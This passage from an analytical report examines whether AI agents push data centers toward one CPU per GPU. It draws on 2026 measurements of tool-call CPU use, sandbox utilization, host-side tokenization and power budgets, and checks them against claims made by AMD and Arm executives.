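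Zheng and colleagues calculated this from tasks they ran one at a time. Choi and colleagues object that nobody ran 32 or 64 agents together to check it, and that overlapping bursts can slow agents down long before average use is high. The memory limit also depends on how memory is allocated. In the most extreme task, memory use averaged 264 megabytes but briefly peaked at about four gigabytes. If agents can safely share memory instead of each reserving the maximum, more of them fit on a machine and the CPU becomes the limit sooner.

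These low averages are hard to reconcile with the CPU-intensive tool calls in *AgentLens*. Tools took about a third of GLM's time after start-up, so even if all of its CPU use had occurred during tool calls, those calls would have averaged only about a fifth of a core. Differences in the tasks probably explain much of the gap, because a numerical test can occupy many cores while a package download occupies almost none. Both studies still found short bursts of CPU use separated by long quiet periods.

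Real users add further pauses. Chang and colleagues also analyzed 35,037 sessions of a coding agent in commercial use, all from one day. In the median session, the model or tools were running only 20% of the time. The rest was waiting, such as for a person to approve an action or send the next instruction, and the sandbox remained allocated throughout.

If an operator reserves a core for each sandbox, it needs more cores because of these pauses. *TideSand* gives the example of two sandboxes that each compute for one second and then wait one second for the model. With a core each, both cores are idle half the time, but one core can serve both sandboxes if their turns alternate. If the turns overlap, the system can briefly delay one model reply, which has the same effect on the agent as a slightly slower model. Some of the current demand for sandbox CPUs may therefore come from how operators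 assign cores, and better software could reduce it.

### What more or faster cores change

In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026), Adiletta, Ji and colleagues at Brown University tested how much a better CPU speeds up a coding agent. They recorded an agent's actions on 39 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, then replayed the same actions on an Intel desktop CPU under different settings. They subtracted the model's simulated time, so the results cover only the CPU's side of the work.

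Going from one core to four made the median task at most 5% faster, and going to eight added almost nothing. Raising the clock speed from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, a factor of 2.2, made it 15% faster. Doubling memory speed changed the median by about 1%.

If part of each task speeds up in proportion to the clock and the rest does not speed up at all, the 1.15-times gain from the higher clock speed means that the first part took only roughly a quarter of the time at the lower speed. The rest presumably includes waiting for disks, networks and fixed delays. Much of the time that researchers assign to "the CPU side" may therefore not be computing.

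An agent that takes one step after another leaves additional cores idle, but a data center can use those cores to run other agents. When Adiletta and colleagues ran eight agents on eight cores, the median task ran at 0.83 to 0.86 times its single-agent speed, because the cores shared memory and other parts of the chip. Clock speed also mattered more, with a gain of 1.34 times over the same range. The study used a desktop processor, one model and one set of command-line tasks, so server results could differ.

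Choi and colleagues did find a very large benefit from additional cores, though for only one of the workloads. They sent one request every two seconds and raised the number of cores available to the tools from two to eight:

| Workload | Speed-up from two to eight cores | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching local documents (HotpotQA) | 13 times | Local CPU capacity |
| Coding (SWE-bench) | 1.88 times | A mixture of tests and model calls |
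| Researching on the web (BFCLv4) | 1.04 times | Waiting for remote services |

Quadrupling the cores can make a system thirteen times as fast only if it also removes a queue. With two cores, searches arrived faster than the server could complete them, so a queue formed. Choi and colleagues then limited the number of simultaneous searches to the number of cores, which alone made document search 3.2 times as fast on average. The same kind of limit on the coding agent's commands slowed the agent by a factor of 2.8, because the commands had to wait and gained little from reduced competition for the cores.

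The coding agent's speedup from eight cores also depended on how quickly the model responded. At the recorded response times, the agent ran 1.88 times as fast on eight cores as on two. When the model took three times as long to respond, the speedup fell to 1.09 times. Slower responses spread the commands out, so fewer competed for the CPU at once. As models get faster, each coding agent should need more CPU capacity.

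The bottleneck on a busy server may also be the disk rather than the CPU. When the researchers raised the rate to six requests per second, tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming problems, took 6.4 times as long. The disk had been close to its limit even at the lowest rate, so more cores would not have solved the problem.

Larger machines can still run out of cores when they run too many agents. Raj and colleagues doubled the number of simultaneous coding requests from 64 to 128. The average shell command then took 1.53 times as long on the 64-core Intel CPU and 1.94 times as long on the 72-core Grace, while model calls took at most 1.18 times as long, so the GPUs were waiting for the tools, as Papermaster described.

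Operators can buy more CPUs or admit fewer requests at once. When Raj and colleagues lowered their web agent's limit on simultaneous requests from 256 to 64, the same machine completed up to 1.7 times as many requests per second, because the cores lost less time switching between processes. Operators should therefore fix the scheduling before deciding they need a larger CPU.

Chang and colleagues found that large single jobs can benefit from many cores. They chose ten command-line tasks with heavy code execution and gave each sandbox between 8 and 96 cores. In the three tasks they reported in detail, adding cores reduced the time spent in the sandbox until the model became the bottleneck. These tasks are much heavier than the short commands in the Brown University tests, but ordinary programming includes both kinds.

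### Sandboxes for training agents

Companies also run tools at large scale when training models to act as agents. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful behavior more likely. For a coding task, each attempt needs a sandbox where the model can run commands, and the score usually comes from a set of tests.

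*Sandman* (2026) reports that Amazon's sandbox service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks, an average of about 2.6 per second, for 122 training runs of coding agents. Up to 432 Nvidia B200 GPUs were active at once. Even when enough processors were free, many simultaneous requests sometimes overloaded the software that admits sandboxes and sets up their networks.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has built a similar system, which handles all sandbox work for reinforcement learning and evaluation from its V3.2 model to V4.1, according to *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026). People could not prepare enough practice environments by hand, so DeepSeek also lets agents use CPU time on the same machines to build them.

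The most useful hardware figures come from *ARL-Tangram* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Peking University and the electronics company Xiaomi. It describes a cluster for training Xiaomi's MiMo models with up to 48 servers of eight GPUs each, alongside 15 CPU servers of 256 AMD cores each for sandboxes and tests. That is 3,840 cores for up to 384 GPUs, or ten cores per GPU at full size, not counting the host CPUs in the GPU servers. These figures describe the capacity installed for a particular set of experiments, not a recommended ratio.

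The sandboxes were in use for only 47% of their lifetime on average, so Xiao and colleagues assigned cores to individual commands instead of whole attempts. This approach suited scoring especially well because many tests can run at once, and their software gave a single scoring job up to 32 cores. Compared with the usual method on the same hardware, the average tool call or scoring job took less than a quarter of the time, and each training step ran 1.4 times as fast. Much of the improvement came from taking idle cores away from waiting sandboxes, though having more cores available also speeds up this kind of training.

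Some training tools don't need separate CPU servers. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes lightweight sandboxes for general tasks that each used about 200 megabytes of memory at peak. Together, 512 of them took up 5% of the main memory on one of Nvidia's DGX GPU servers. In tests with a DeepSeek model, running code in the sandbox took 2.3% of the total time. Software repair puts a heavier load on servers. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that 256 simultaneous coding environments on one server competed for the CPU and the disk, which slowed the attempts. Splitting them across two servers cut preparation time to about what it was for 128 environments on one.

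Training can also use more GPUs. In one of Xiaomi's methods, the "teacher" models that score the attempts run on hundreds of separate GPUs.

### Agents that fit Papermaster's description

Coding agents come closest to fitting Papermaster's argument when they compile large programs or run long test suites, and when enough of them share a server that their bursts of CPU work overlap. Training such agents fits more reliably, because scoring each attempt normally means running tests. An agent that makes a small edit and runs a two-second test adds little CPU demand, even though its log may contain dozens of tool calls.

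Retrieval agents fit Papermaster's argument if they search large collections on the company's own CPUs. Some scientific agents also fit, depending on the size of the problem, as the chemistry workload showed. But an agent that sends its searches to an outside service mostly waits for the results. The service needs processors to answer, so the CPU demand may move to another company's data center, but the agent's latency share doesn't measure that demand.

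Papermaster's argument applies poorly to agents whose main tools are neural networks or whose experiments run on GPUs. How well it applies to desktop agents is less clear. They spend most of their time in the sandbox, but without measurements in core-seconds we can't know how much of that time is spent computing.

Papermaster drew none of these distinctions on stage. The measurements support the narrower claim that certain common tools can delay an agent and its GPUs when too few CPU cores are available.

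Such tools don't always need an x86 CPU, either. Raj and colleagues ran all five of their workloads, including coding, on Nvidia's Grace, an Arm processor.

Costs may strengthen the case for CPUs over time. According to *TideSand*, the price of tokens from models of equal ability fell steeply over the past year, while the price of CPU sandboxes stayed roughly flat. If that continues, sandboxes will make up a growing share of the cost of running an agent, even if the agent uses no more cores. Operators will then have a stronger reason to stop reserving a core for every agent that is waiting for a reply.

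## Preparing and launching model requests on the CPU

Besides orchestration and tools, Papermaster's argument involves the host CPU's work on each model call. He says that growing contexts need more CPU and that system design is about "feeding the beast", and both remarks are relevant to this work.

In *AI Compute*, Papermaster described the beast in that phrase as "that huge CPU, GPU, your compute engines", and in *Mark Papermaster, AMD* it is a processor core that takes in data from memory. The phrase therefore doesn't imply that GPUs need more CPUs to supply them, or any particular number of CPUs per GPU. But the same logic applies to the host CPU, because a GPU sits idle whenever its instructions arrive late.

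### The host CPU's work in one model call

Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference*, studied this work in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers. When the invoice agent sends the model an error message from a failed test, the host CPU does the following:

1. It receives the request over the network and reads the text.
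2. It tokenizes the text. The tokenizer cuts it into short pieces, such as words and groups of digits, then joins characters within each piece according to a fixed list of merges.
3. It schedules the request. The scheduler checks which parts of the context the GPUs have already processed, sets aside GPU memory for the rest and combines the request with those of other users.
4. It launches the GPU work. A separate process for each GPU starts the calculations, which consist of many small GPU programs, or kernels.
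5. It handles each output token. Software on the CPU checks whether the reply has ended or contains a tool call, then launches the calculation of the next token.

The CPU has to launch GPU work about 200 times to generate a 200-token reply. A technique called CUDA Graphs reduces the CPU's work for each launch by recording a fixed sequence of kernels once and replaying it with a single command. The CPU still has to issue that command for every token and do the work that changes from one token to the next.

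### How one late process stalls a group of GPUs

Large models often run with each layer split among four or eight GPUs. Each GPU calculates its part of a layer, then exchanges results with the others before starting the next. No GPU can finish the exchange until all have joined. If one of eight launch processes has to wait a millisecond for a free CPU core, its GPU starts a millisecond late and the other seven wait for it.

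Chung and colleagues measured this effect with a small Llama model on four GPUs under heavy load. With 6 CPU cores instead of 32, the calculations took almost exactly as long, but the exchanges between GPUs took 3.47 times as long on average. At the 99th percentile, an exchange lasted 1.3 seconds on one GPU and 5.1 to 6.2 seconds on the three waiting for it. Nvidia's standard monitoring tool counts a waiting GPU as busy, so an operator could easily conclude that the server needs more GPUs when it needs a few more CPU cores.

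The scheduler can cause a similar delay. It sends each set of instructions to all the launch processes at once and can't send the next set until every process has read the current one. Adding cores roughly halved the longest delays in this part of the software but didn't eliminate them, because the scheduler still had to wait for the slowest process. Chung and colleagues found the same design in two other major serving programs, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM.

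### Cached context and repeated tokenization

Agents add work for the host CPU that ordinary chatbots mostly don't, because each agent call repeats nearly all of a long context. Prefix caching reuses the GPU's saved computations for the repeated part, but the software can recognize that part only by its token numbers, so it has to tokenize the text first. Common programs, including vLLM, tokenize the whole context again at every turn.

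Tokenizing just the new text and attaching the result to the old tokens can produce the wrong tokens. In an example from *TokTier* (Zhang and Cao, 2026), the old text ends in "pipe" and the new text begins with "line". Llama 3.1's tokenizer turns "pipeline" into one token, but produces two if it processes the halves separately. The model would then receive different input, and the cache would no longer match from that point on.

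Suppose an agent has a context of 100,000 tokens and a tool returns 256 more. Without prefix caching, the GPU must process all 100,256 tokens before generating a reply. With prefix caching, it processes only the 256 new ones. The CPU tokenizes all 100,256 either way. If ten tool calls in a row each return 256 tokens, then, ignoring the model's own replies, the GPU processes 2,560 new tokens with caching while the CPU tokenizes 1,014,080.

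Siavashi, Schwinte and colleagues (2026) found in *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* that the default tokenizer in Dynamo, Nvidia's serving software, took 235 milliseconds to tokenize a request of 121,000 tokens. At that rate, the CPU in the example spends about 0.2 seconds tokenizing each turn, or two seconds over all ten.

Researchers usually compare this with the time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first token of the reply. With a 130,000-token prompt for a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100, Siavashi and colleagues found that tokenization took 2% of that time when the cache was empty and 67% when it already held most of the prompt. The share rose because the GPU had much less to do, not because tokenization was slower.

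Papermaster's remark about context is therefore right only under certain conditions. A long new context adds far more work for the GPU than for the CPU, but when the cache already holds most of the context, tokenization can take longer than the GPU's share of the preparation. Most agent calls reuse cached context. In 153,951 calls that Zhang and Cao collected from six users of coding agents, only 1.0% to 3.6% started a session or rebuilt its context, and the cache supplied 94.1% of all input tokens.

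Chung and colleagues found that tokenization took an even higher share of the time to first token, reaching about 80% when they sent many long requests at once. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and Qwen3 30B on four, with contexts of 1,600 to 102,400 tokens and a new 256-token tool result in each request.

However, time to first token leaves out most of the reply. The median reply in the *TraceLab* coding sessions was 214 tokens. In one of Siavashi and colleagues' tests, a 32-billion-parameter model took about 17 milliseconds per token on a busy H100. At that speed the reply takes 3.6 seconds, and the 0.2 seconds of tokenization are about 5% of the call. A user waiting for the first word would notice that delay, but it doesn't make the CPU the main processor in the call.

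### How many cores the GPUs needed

In their main experiment, Chung and colleagues sent vLLM a steady stream of requests, some as long as 114,000 tokens, and timed a separate request of 2,800 tokens. They used servers with four or eight H100 GPUs and varied the number of CPU cores from one more than the number of GPUs (five cores for four GPUs, nine for eight) to eight per GPU.

With the longer background requests, increasing the CPU allocation from the smallest to an ample one cut the time to first token by a factor of 1.47 to 7.11. Some of the smallest configurations timed out at the 200-second limit. Once the CPU fell behind, unfinished requests piled up and slowed it further.

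The starved servers had barely more than one CPU core per GPU. vLLM alone runs two more processes than there are GPUs, so at least two processes had to share a core even before the tokenizer started its own threads. Adding one more core gave each process its own, but the first token still took 2.63 times as long on average as with ample cores. In the four-GPU trace, 5 cores were almost fully busy for up to 100 seconds, while with 8 or more cores the bursts of work finished within seconds.

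These are large gains from very few cores. The largest allocation, eight cores per GPU, is far below one CPU chip per GPU. One 64-core chip can supply that many cores to each of eight GPUs, which is the 1:8 ratio that Papermaster described as outdated. However, the experiment left out some of the host's work, since each background request was limited to one output token and no agent tools ran on the same machine.

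AMD's advice to customers fits these results. *Agentic AI Isn’t One Workload. It’s an End-to-End Workflow* (AMD, 2026) recommends host CPUs with fast cores and says that "sometimes fewer are needed than you might think". Its example is a 64-core EPYC model that runs at up to 5 gigahertz. The article says the highest core counts suit sandboxes and tool calls, where many agents run at once.

Chung and colleagues examined 4.65 million job records from two university computing clusters in 2024 to see how often users request too few CPU cores. On the teaching cluster, where the default was one core per task, some users reserved a single core along with four or eight H100s. The research cluster assigned cores in proportion to GPUs, but many jobs still had fewer than eight cores per GPU.

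These records are weak evidence about agent services. They include student exercises and physics and chemistry simulations, and most probably have nothing to do with serving language models. They also reflect how users divided up machines, many of which may have had idle cores. In those cases, changing a job scheduler setting would fix the problem without buying more CPUs.

When a server does have too few cores, adding more is cheap. Chung and colleagues calculated that 16 more virtual cores would raise the hourly price of an eight-H100 cloud server by about 1.5%, from $55.04 to $55.84. An operator losing GPU time to a slow host therefore has good reason to add them. But the low price also means that the extra sales for CPU makers are small compared with what the operator spends on GPUs.

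### Software that reduces the load

A better tokenizer removes much of the problem without new hardware. Zhang and Cao combined their record of coding-agent calls, which had an average context of 117,000 tokens, with measured processing times to estimate how many cores tokenization occupies:

| Method | CPU time per request | Cores per 1,000 GPUs at 0.5 requests per second per GPU | Cores per 1,000 GPUs at 5 requests per second per GPU |
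|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Hugging Face tokenizer | 228.1 ms | 114 | 1,140 |
| fastokens, a faster CPU tokenizer | 13.4 ms | 6.7 | 67 |
| TokTier's incremental method with a fast tokenizer | 2.3 ms | 1.1 | 11 |

Even the slowest method at the higher request rate needs little more than one core per GPU. These figures are averages and include no spare capacity for bursts or for competition between processes.

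Siavashi and colleagues show how much that competition can matter. They ran a Dynamo front end, which tokenizes requests for a whole group of GPUs, on one of a server's two Intel CPUs. With the default tokenizer, it could handle only 18.5 requests per second, each 121,000 tokens long, while keeping the time to first token under two seconds for 99% of requests. They estimate that two busy GPUs handle that much traffic. With gigatoken, an open-source tokenizer that also runs on CPUs, the same front end handled 296 requests per second, the traffic of 32 GPUs.

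A whole CPU for two GPUs is much closer to Papermaster's ratio than anything in Chung and colleagues' experiment. But the GPUs in this test were simulated and ran far faster than real ones, and four out of five requests opened a new session. Real GPUs would take much longer to process so much new text, so they would need fewer requests from the front end. Replacing the tokenizer alone produced a sixteenfold gain, which also suggests that an operator with this problem should make that change before buying CPUs.

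TokTier avoids most of the repeated work by keeping the token numbers from an agent's previous call and tokenizing only the new text plus the last 512 characters of the old. It joins the old and new results at a point where they agree and where later text can't change the earlier tokens. If it finds no such point, it tries a longer stretch and eventually the whole text. In a replay of 56,052 additions from recorded agent sessions, the first attempt worked in all but three. The median addition took 0.5 to 1.1 milliseconds for contexts between 100,000 and 3 million characters.

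The method works only if an agent's next call reaches the process that stored its tokens. It doesn't support every tokenizer and helps little when contexts are short. Zhang and Cao reduced vLLM's median time to first token by 16% to 34% under load, but they found no clear difference with 28,000-token contexts and no competing requests.

Siavashi and colleagues moved tokenization to the GPU instead. Their program, GraphTok, finds the boundaries between pieces of text in parallel and processes many pieces at once. It cut Dynamo's tokenization time for a 121,000-token request from 235 to 1.2 milliseconds. When it shared an H100 with a busy language model, it used at most 1.3% of the GPU's time at 5.5 long requests per second and did not measurably slow the model.

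Gigatoken, which runs on the CPU, provides most of that improvement. When 128 coding agents ran their tools on the same server as the front end, the median time to first token was 662 milliseconds with Dynamo's default tokenizer, 33 with gigatoken and 29 with GraphTok. GraphTok's main advantage over gigatoken was leaving more CPU time for the agents' tools. It used 0.19 milliseconds of CPU time for a 130,000-token request, compared with 1.68 for gigatoken.

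Operators can already use some of these methods. vLLM supports fastokens as an option, and Dynamo can reuse token numbers up to the end of a completed message. This reuse was off by default in the version that Siavashi and colleagues tested, but Zhang and Cao report that Nvidia turned it on by default in June 2026. If such methods spread, tokenization could need ten or more times less CPU capacity, even as contexts grow, so this part of the new CPU demand may not last.

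The rest of the host's work is harder to remove. When Chung and colleagues repeated one test with fastokens, a server with 5 cores for four GPUs could finally handle 16 requests per second, but its first token still took 2.13 times as long as with ample cores. At 28 requests per second, the server still timed out. In Siavashi and colleagues' shared-server test, replacing gigatoken with GraphTok reduced the front end's total CPU time per request by only 13%, because the front end still had to read, format and forward several hundred kilobytes of text.

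Some researchers want to remove the CPU from this path by using GPU programs that run continuously and fetch their own work. That would require rebuilding much of the serving software, and moving only part of the work may not help. When Chen had the GPU launch its own next steps but left the CPU's existing decisions on the CPU, the system ran slower in all 60 configurations tested.

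## From CPU time to the number of CPUs per GPU

A tool call that keeps one core busy for ten seconds uses ten core-seconds on any server. The number of CPUs an operator must buy also depends on how many agents each GPU serves, how many cores each CPU has and how long those cores sit idle. Papermaster left out these factors when he told Jalbout that the ratio was "literally becoming one CPU to one GPU".

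### What 1:8, 1:4 and 1:1 count

These ratios count chips. Counting cores, watts or dollars gives different answers for the same machine.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) describes the GPU servers in Kestrel, a supercomputer at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in Colorado. Each server has two 64-core AMD EPYC CPUs and four Nvidia H100 GPUs, which is one CPU for every two GPUs, or 32 CPU cores per GPU. At full load, a CPU draws up to 360 watts and a GPU up to 700, so the server's CPU-to-GPU power ratio is about 1:4. When the server is idle, a CPU draws 64 watts and a GPU 73, so the power ratio is close to the 1:2 ratio of chips.

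Cloud prices in Chung and colleagues' study of host CPUs give a rough idea of the cost in dollars. An H100 with its share of the server cost $6.88 an hour, and each extra virtual core cost five cents an hour. Cloud companies usually rent out one physical x86 core as two virtual ones, so 32 physical cores would cost about $3.20 an hour, nearly half as much as the GPU.

The number of CPUs per GPU also depends on which servers one counts. Kestrel has 156 GPU servers and 2,314 servers with only CPUs. The whole machine has at least four CPUs per GPU, while the GPU servers alone have one CPU for every two GPUs. Scientists ran simulations on such CPU servers long before agents existed.

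Helios, AMD's rack of 72 GPUs, has one EPYC CPU for every four GPUs. When AMD presented the design in January 2026, it said the rack had more than 4,600 CPU cores, or about 64 per GPU.

| System | CPU chips to GPUs | CPU cores per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Helios | 1:4 | 64 |
| Kestrel, GPU servers only | 1:2 | 32 |
| Intel test machine used by Raj and colleagues | 1:1 | 64 |
| Nvidia Grace test machine used by Raj and colleagues | 1:1 | 72 |
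| Xiaomi's training cluster, tool servers only | Not reported | 10 |
| Helion, AMD's cabinet for agents | 8:1 with 256-core chips | Up to 2,048 |

Helios has a quarter as many CPUs per GPU as the Intel test machine but the same number of CPU cores per GPU. An operator who replaced 64-core CPUs with 256-core ones could go from one CPU per GPU to one for every four GPUs and keep the same number of cores. CPUs of that size are now common. In *Arm’s $15 Billion CPU Opportunity Hinges on Agentic Data Center Design*, the industry analyst Burke (2026) lists 256 cores for AMD's Venice and 288 for Intel's Clearwater Forest. A data center can therefore add a lot of CPU capacity while its ratio of CPUs to GPUs barely changes.

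### Lisa Su's version and the separate racks

On AMD's first-quarter earnings call in May 2026, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked Su whether growth in CPUs for agents would come at the expense of GPUs. According to the transcript from AMD (2026), Su answered that the ratio of CPUs to GPUs was "very hard to call exactly". She said the CPU had mainly been a host node in the past, at 1:4 or 1:8, and the ratio was now "getting closer to a 1 to 1 configuration".

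AMD's transcript then has Su imagining "more CPUs and GPUs", which makes little sense. Overclock3D's *AMD claims agentic AI is driving CPU focus in AI infrastructure* quotes another transcript of the same answer, with "more CPUs than GPUs". Su was describing the direction of a shift, and was more cautious than Papermaster, who described it as almost complete two months later.

Su said AMD based its forecast of CPU demand on customers' long-term plans and its own workload analysis. She gave no measured ratio from either. Customers' plans are good evidence of what they intend to order, but the plans may include spare capacity and orders placed early because supply is tight.

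She expected CPUs that do the work of agents to contribute most of the growth, ahead of general-purpose CPUs and head nodes. The old ratios of 1:4 and 1:8 include only head nodes, while the new one apparently adds the CPUs for agents, so part of the shift may come from counting more kinds of machine. AMD has not explained whether the new ratio includes CPUs that were in use before the agents that now rely on them, such as the CPU for a database that a company has run for ten years.

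The same month, Dan McNamara, who runs AMD's server business, explained where the new CPUs would go in *Agentic AI Changes the CPU/GPU Equation* (2026). He wrote that many customers wrongly expect to put more CPUs into their GPU servers. He expects them to install separate racks of CPU servers alongside the GPU racks, connected by a fast network. This explains how AMD can promote 1:1 while selling Helios at 1:4. It also makes the claim harder to check, because counting the CPUs in a GPU server is not enough. One would also need to know which CPU racks in the data center work for agents, and for how much of the day.

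### A formula for cores per GPU

Suppose that *B* agents are generating text on one GPU at any moment. Each agent alternates between *M* seconds in the model and *T* seconds in tools. Every second, *B* ÷ *M* agents finish a model call and start a tool call, which lasts *T* seconds. The number of agents using tools at any moment is therefore *B* × *T* ÷ *M*. If each tool call keeps *k* cores busy on average, and the operator keeps a fraction *u* of the installed cores busy, then:

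installed cores per GPU = *B* × *k* × (*T* ÷ *M*) ÷ *u*

The formula counts only the cores that run tools, and it assumes a steady flow of agents. Host work and orchestration need additional cores, though usually far fewer. If a model runs across eight GPUs, *B* is the number of agents generating on the whole group divided by eight.

As an illustration, take 64 agents generating at once on a GPU, with equal time in the model and in tools:

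| Cores busy per tool call (*k*) | CPU utilization (*u*) | Cores per GPU | Ratio with 64-core CPUs | Ratio with 256-core CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64 | 1:1 | 1:4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.4 | 1:10 | 1:40 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 192 | 3:1 | 3:4 |

With a 192-core CPU, the last case is exactly one CPU per GPU. Tools take half of each agent's time in all three cases, but the number of cores varies by a factor of 30. A 50% latency share is therefore compatible with both Papermaster's 1:1 ratio and one large CPU for every 40 GPUs.

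Faster GPUs also raise the result, because they increase *B* ÷ *M*, the number of model calls a GPU completes per second. Faster GPUs alone could therefore account for part of a move toward 1:1.

### Realistic values

Few studies report *B*, the number of agents generating at once. *KAIROS* (Yuan, Chowdhury and Talati, 2026) ran coding agents with a 30-billion-parameter model on a single H100 GPU, starting a new agent about every 12 seconds. The GPU served an average of 17 agents in parallel, but that number probably includes agents waiting for their tools. If half were waiting, *B* would be about 8.5. With *k* at 1 and *u* at one third, the GPU would then need about 26 cores, and a 256-core CPU could supply ten such GPUs.

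GPUs with more memory can hold more agents' saved contexts, so *B* should be higher on the newest racks than on a single H100.

The evidence on *k* conflicts. Most tool calls in *AgentLens* used more than one core, but those in the *AgentCgroup* runs with a local model averaged at most about a fifth of a core.

The ratio *T* ÷ *M* follows from the latency shares. A coding agent that spends 18% of its time in tools has a ratio of about 0.2, and one that spends 65% has a ratio of about 1.9.

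Utilization depends as much on the operator as on the agents, because cores the operator reserves for a sandbox sit idle while the model is generating. *Beyond Energy* (2026), a study of the environmental costs of running language models, gave each agent's container 1.5 logical cores. Many x86 cores can run two threads at once, and each thread counts as a logical core. In the illustration above, 64 agents are generating and 64 are using tools. At 1.5 logical cores each, the 128 sandboxes would need 192 logical cores, or 96 physical cores running two threads each.

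Operators can instead overcommit their CPUs by promising the same cores to several sandboxes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* reports that, during a week in early 2026, about 90% of sandboxes used no more than 5% of the CPU capacity they had requested. If each of the 128 sandboxes requested one core and used 5% of it, together they would use the equivalent of only 6.4 cores. Much of the difference between the extremes in the table could therefore come from how operators share their CPUs.

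DeepSeek's sandboxes mostly serve training and evaluation, but the same pattern appears in commercial use. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) measured more than 100 sandboxes on a commercial agent platform and found them mostly idle, with sharp peaks in CPU and memory use during tool calls. Reserving enough CPU and memory for the peaks kept the tools fast but left much of the hardware unused.

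An operator can't remove 95% of the cores just because average use is low, since peaks can coincide and some tasks can't wait. DeepSeek runs game-playing agents that have a fixed time limit for each move. It found that when an agent and other work ran on the two threads of one core, giving the other work a lower priority did not protect the agent well enough. A sensible operator will keep spare capacity, so *u* will stay well below 1.

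Memory can also be the tighter limit, because it must hold all 128 agents in the illustration, including the 64 that are generating text. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng and colleagues measured peaks of two to four gigabytes per task. Reserving that much for every agent would take 256 to 512 gigabytes per GPU, but most of Kestrel's GPU servers have 384 gigabytes of main memory for four GPUs, or 96 gigabytes per GPU. Choi and colleagues measured much lower peaks for coding, between 9 and 156 megabytes, so the memory limit depends heavily on the project an agent works on. Their document-search agent needed up to 98 gigabytes on average to keep its search index in memory.

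Papermaster's remark in *AI Compute* that agents make better use of existing racks also concerns *u*. If a company raises the utilization of its CPU servers from 20% to 40%, the servers can do twice the work without new chips. The remark is notable because it goes against AMD's interest in selling CPUs. But he gave no figures and was answering a question about energy, so we can't infer from it how much of the new work existing servers will absorb. Spare cores also help only if the agents are allowed to use them. An AI company that runs out of sandboxes can't use a bank's idle servers, for example.

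### Where the fourfold figure probably comes from

The fourfold figure that Jalbout had read was probably a forecast by Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive. In March 2026, while introducing Arm's first server CPU of its own, Haas said a gigawatt of data-center capacity has about 30 million CPU cores today and will need 120 million for agents.

The technology news site The Stack introduced the forecast as a rise in "the number of CPUs needed to power agentic workflows", then gave the figures in cores. A reader could easily remember that as four times more CPUs. But Jalbout may have been thinking of a change in the CPU-to-GPU ratio from 1:4 to 1:1, which also quadruples the number of CPUs per GPU.

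Arm's figure is a forecast of cores per gigawatt, not a measure of how much CPU work an agent needs compared with a chatbot. The Next Platform's *Arm Comes Full Circle With Homegrown, AI-Tuned Server CPU* converts it into chips. A modern one-gigawatt AI data center has roughly 500,000 to 600,000 accelerators. At about 100 cores per CPU, 30 million cores are 300,000 CPUs, or about one for every two accelerators. Arm's starting point already has more CPUs per accelerator than AMD's 1:4 and 1:8. At 120 cores per CPU, 120 million cores are a million CPUs, so the number of chips rises only 3.3 times while the number of cores quadruples.

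Haas called 120 million a conservative estimate. The Next Platform explains the figure by saying that agents will query models more than 15 times as often as chatbot users do. But more queries also require more GPUs, so this does not explain why each gigawatt should contain more CPU cores. Arm announced a CPU the same day, so it also had a commercial reason to forecast high demand.

### How much power 120 million cores need

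Arm's forecast is easy to test because it is for a fixed amount of power. According to Burke, Arm's standard air-cooled rack has 8,160 cores and draws 36 kilowatts. About 14,700 of these racks would be needed for 120 million cores, and they would draw 530 megawatts, more than half of the gigawatt.

Figures for other equipment are lower. CIO and Leader's *Intel is putting CPU back at the centre of the AI stack* reports that an Intel rack with 36,864 cores draws about 100 kilowatts.

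| Basis for the estimate | Watts per core | Power for 120 million cores |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, air-cooled rack | 4.4 | 530 megawatts |
| Arm, liquid-cooled rack | 4.4 | 525 megawatts |
| Intel Xeon 6+ rack | 2.7 | 325 megawatts |
| Arm, CPU chips only | 2.2 | 265 megawatts |

The last row leaves out memory, networking, fans and power losses, so it is too low for a working data center. Intel's rack probably uses small, efficient cores, which may each do less work than Arm's. All these figures are maximum ratings, and racks often draw less, but a gigawatt site also has to power its cooling. Vercellino and colleagues put the computing equipment's share at no more than about 90% of a site's total load, which leaves at most 900 megawatts for all the processors.

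The remaining power would run far fewer GPUs. At Arm's figure of 4.4 watts per core, today's 30 million cores use about 130 megawatts of the gigawatt, leaving 870 megawatts for the accelerators and everything else. With 120 million cores, only 470 megawatts would remain, enough for roughly 270,000 to 325,000 accelerators instead of 500,000 to 600,000. The number of cores per accelerator would rise about sevenfold, from 50–60 to around 400.

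Burke came to a similar conclusion. He calculated that Arm's forecast would mean about seven CPU servers for every GPU server, with most of the power going to CPUs. He suggested that the forecast might reflect the unusual needs of Meta, Arm's main partner for the chip, whose recommendation systems use many CPUs.

According to The Stack, Haas acknowledged that adding so many CPUs to a data center already full of GPUs is a problem, and said Arm wants to fit "four times that CPU cores in that same power envelope". Arm's answer is a more efficient core. The Next Platform gives its power draw as 2.2 watts per core, compared with 3.9 watts per core for a large Intel Xeon, both for the chip alone. Each Arm core therefore uses 44% less power, but four times as many cores would still draw more than twice as much in total.

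### Whether CPU demand adds to GPU demand

Su told Arya that CPU demand from agents was "largely additive" to the market for AI chips. She said customers need accelerators to run the models, and the agents then create more CPU tasks. She is right about the work itself, because running a test suite on a CPU doesn't reduce the number of tokens a model has to generate.

In the same answer, though, Su said CPUs would take up a larger percentage of each gigawatt customers install. If the available power is fixed, the percentage for GPUs and other equipment has to fall. Papermaster told Jalbout that the industry is "power limited across the world", so fixed power is a realistic constraint.

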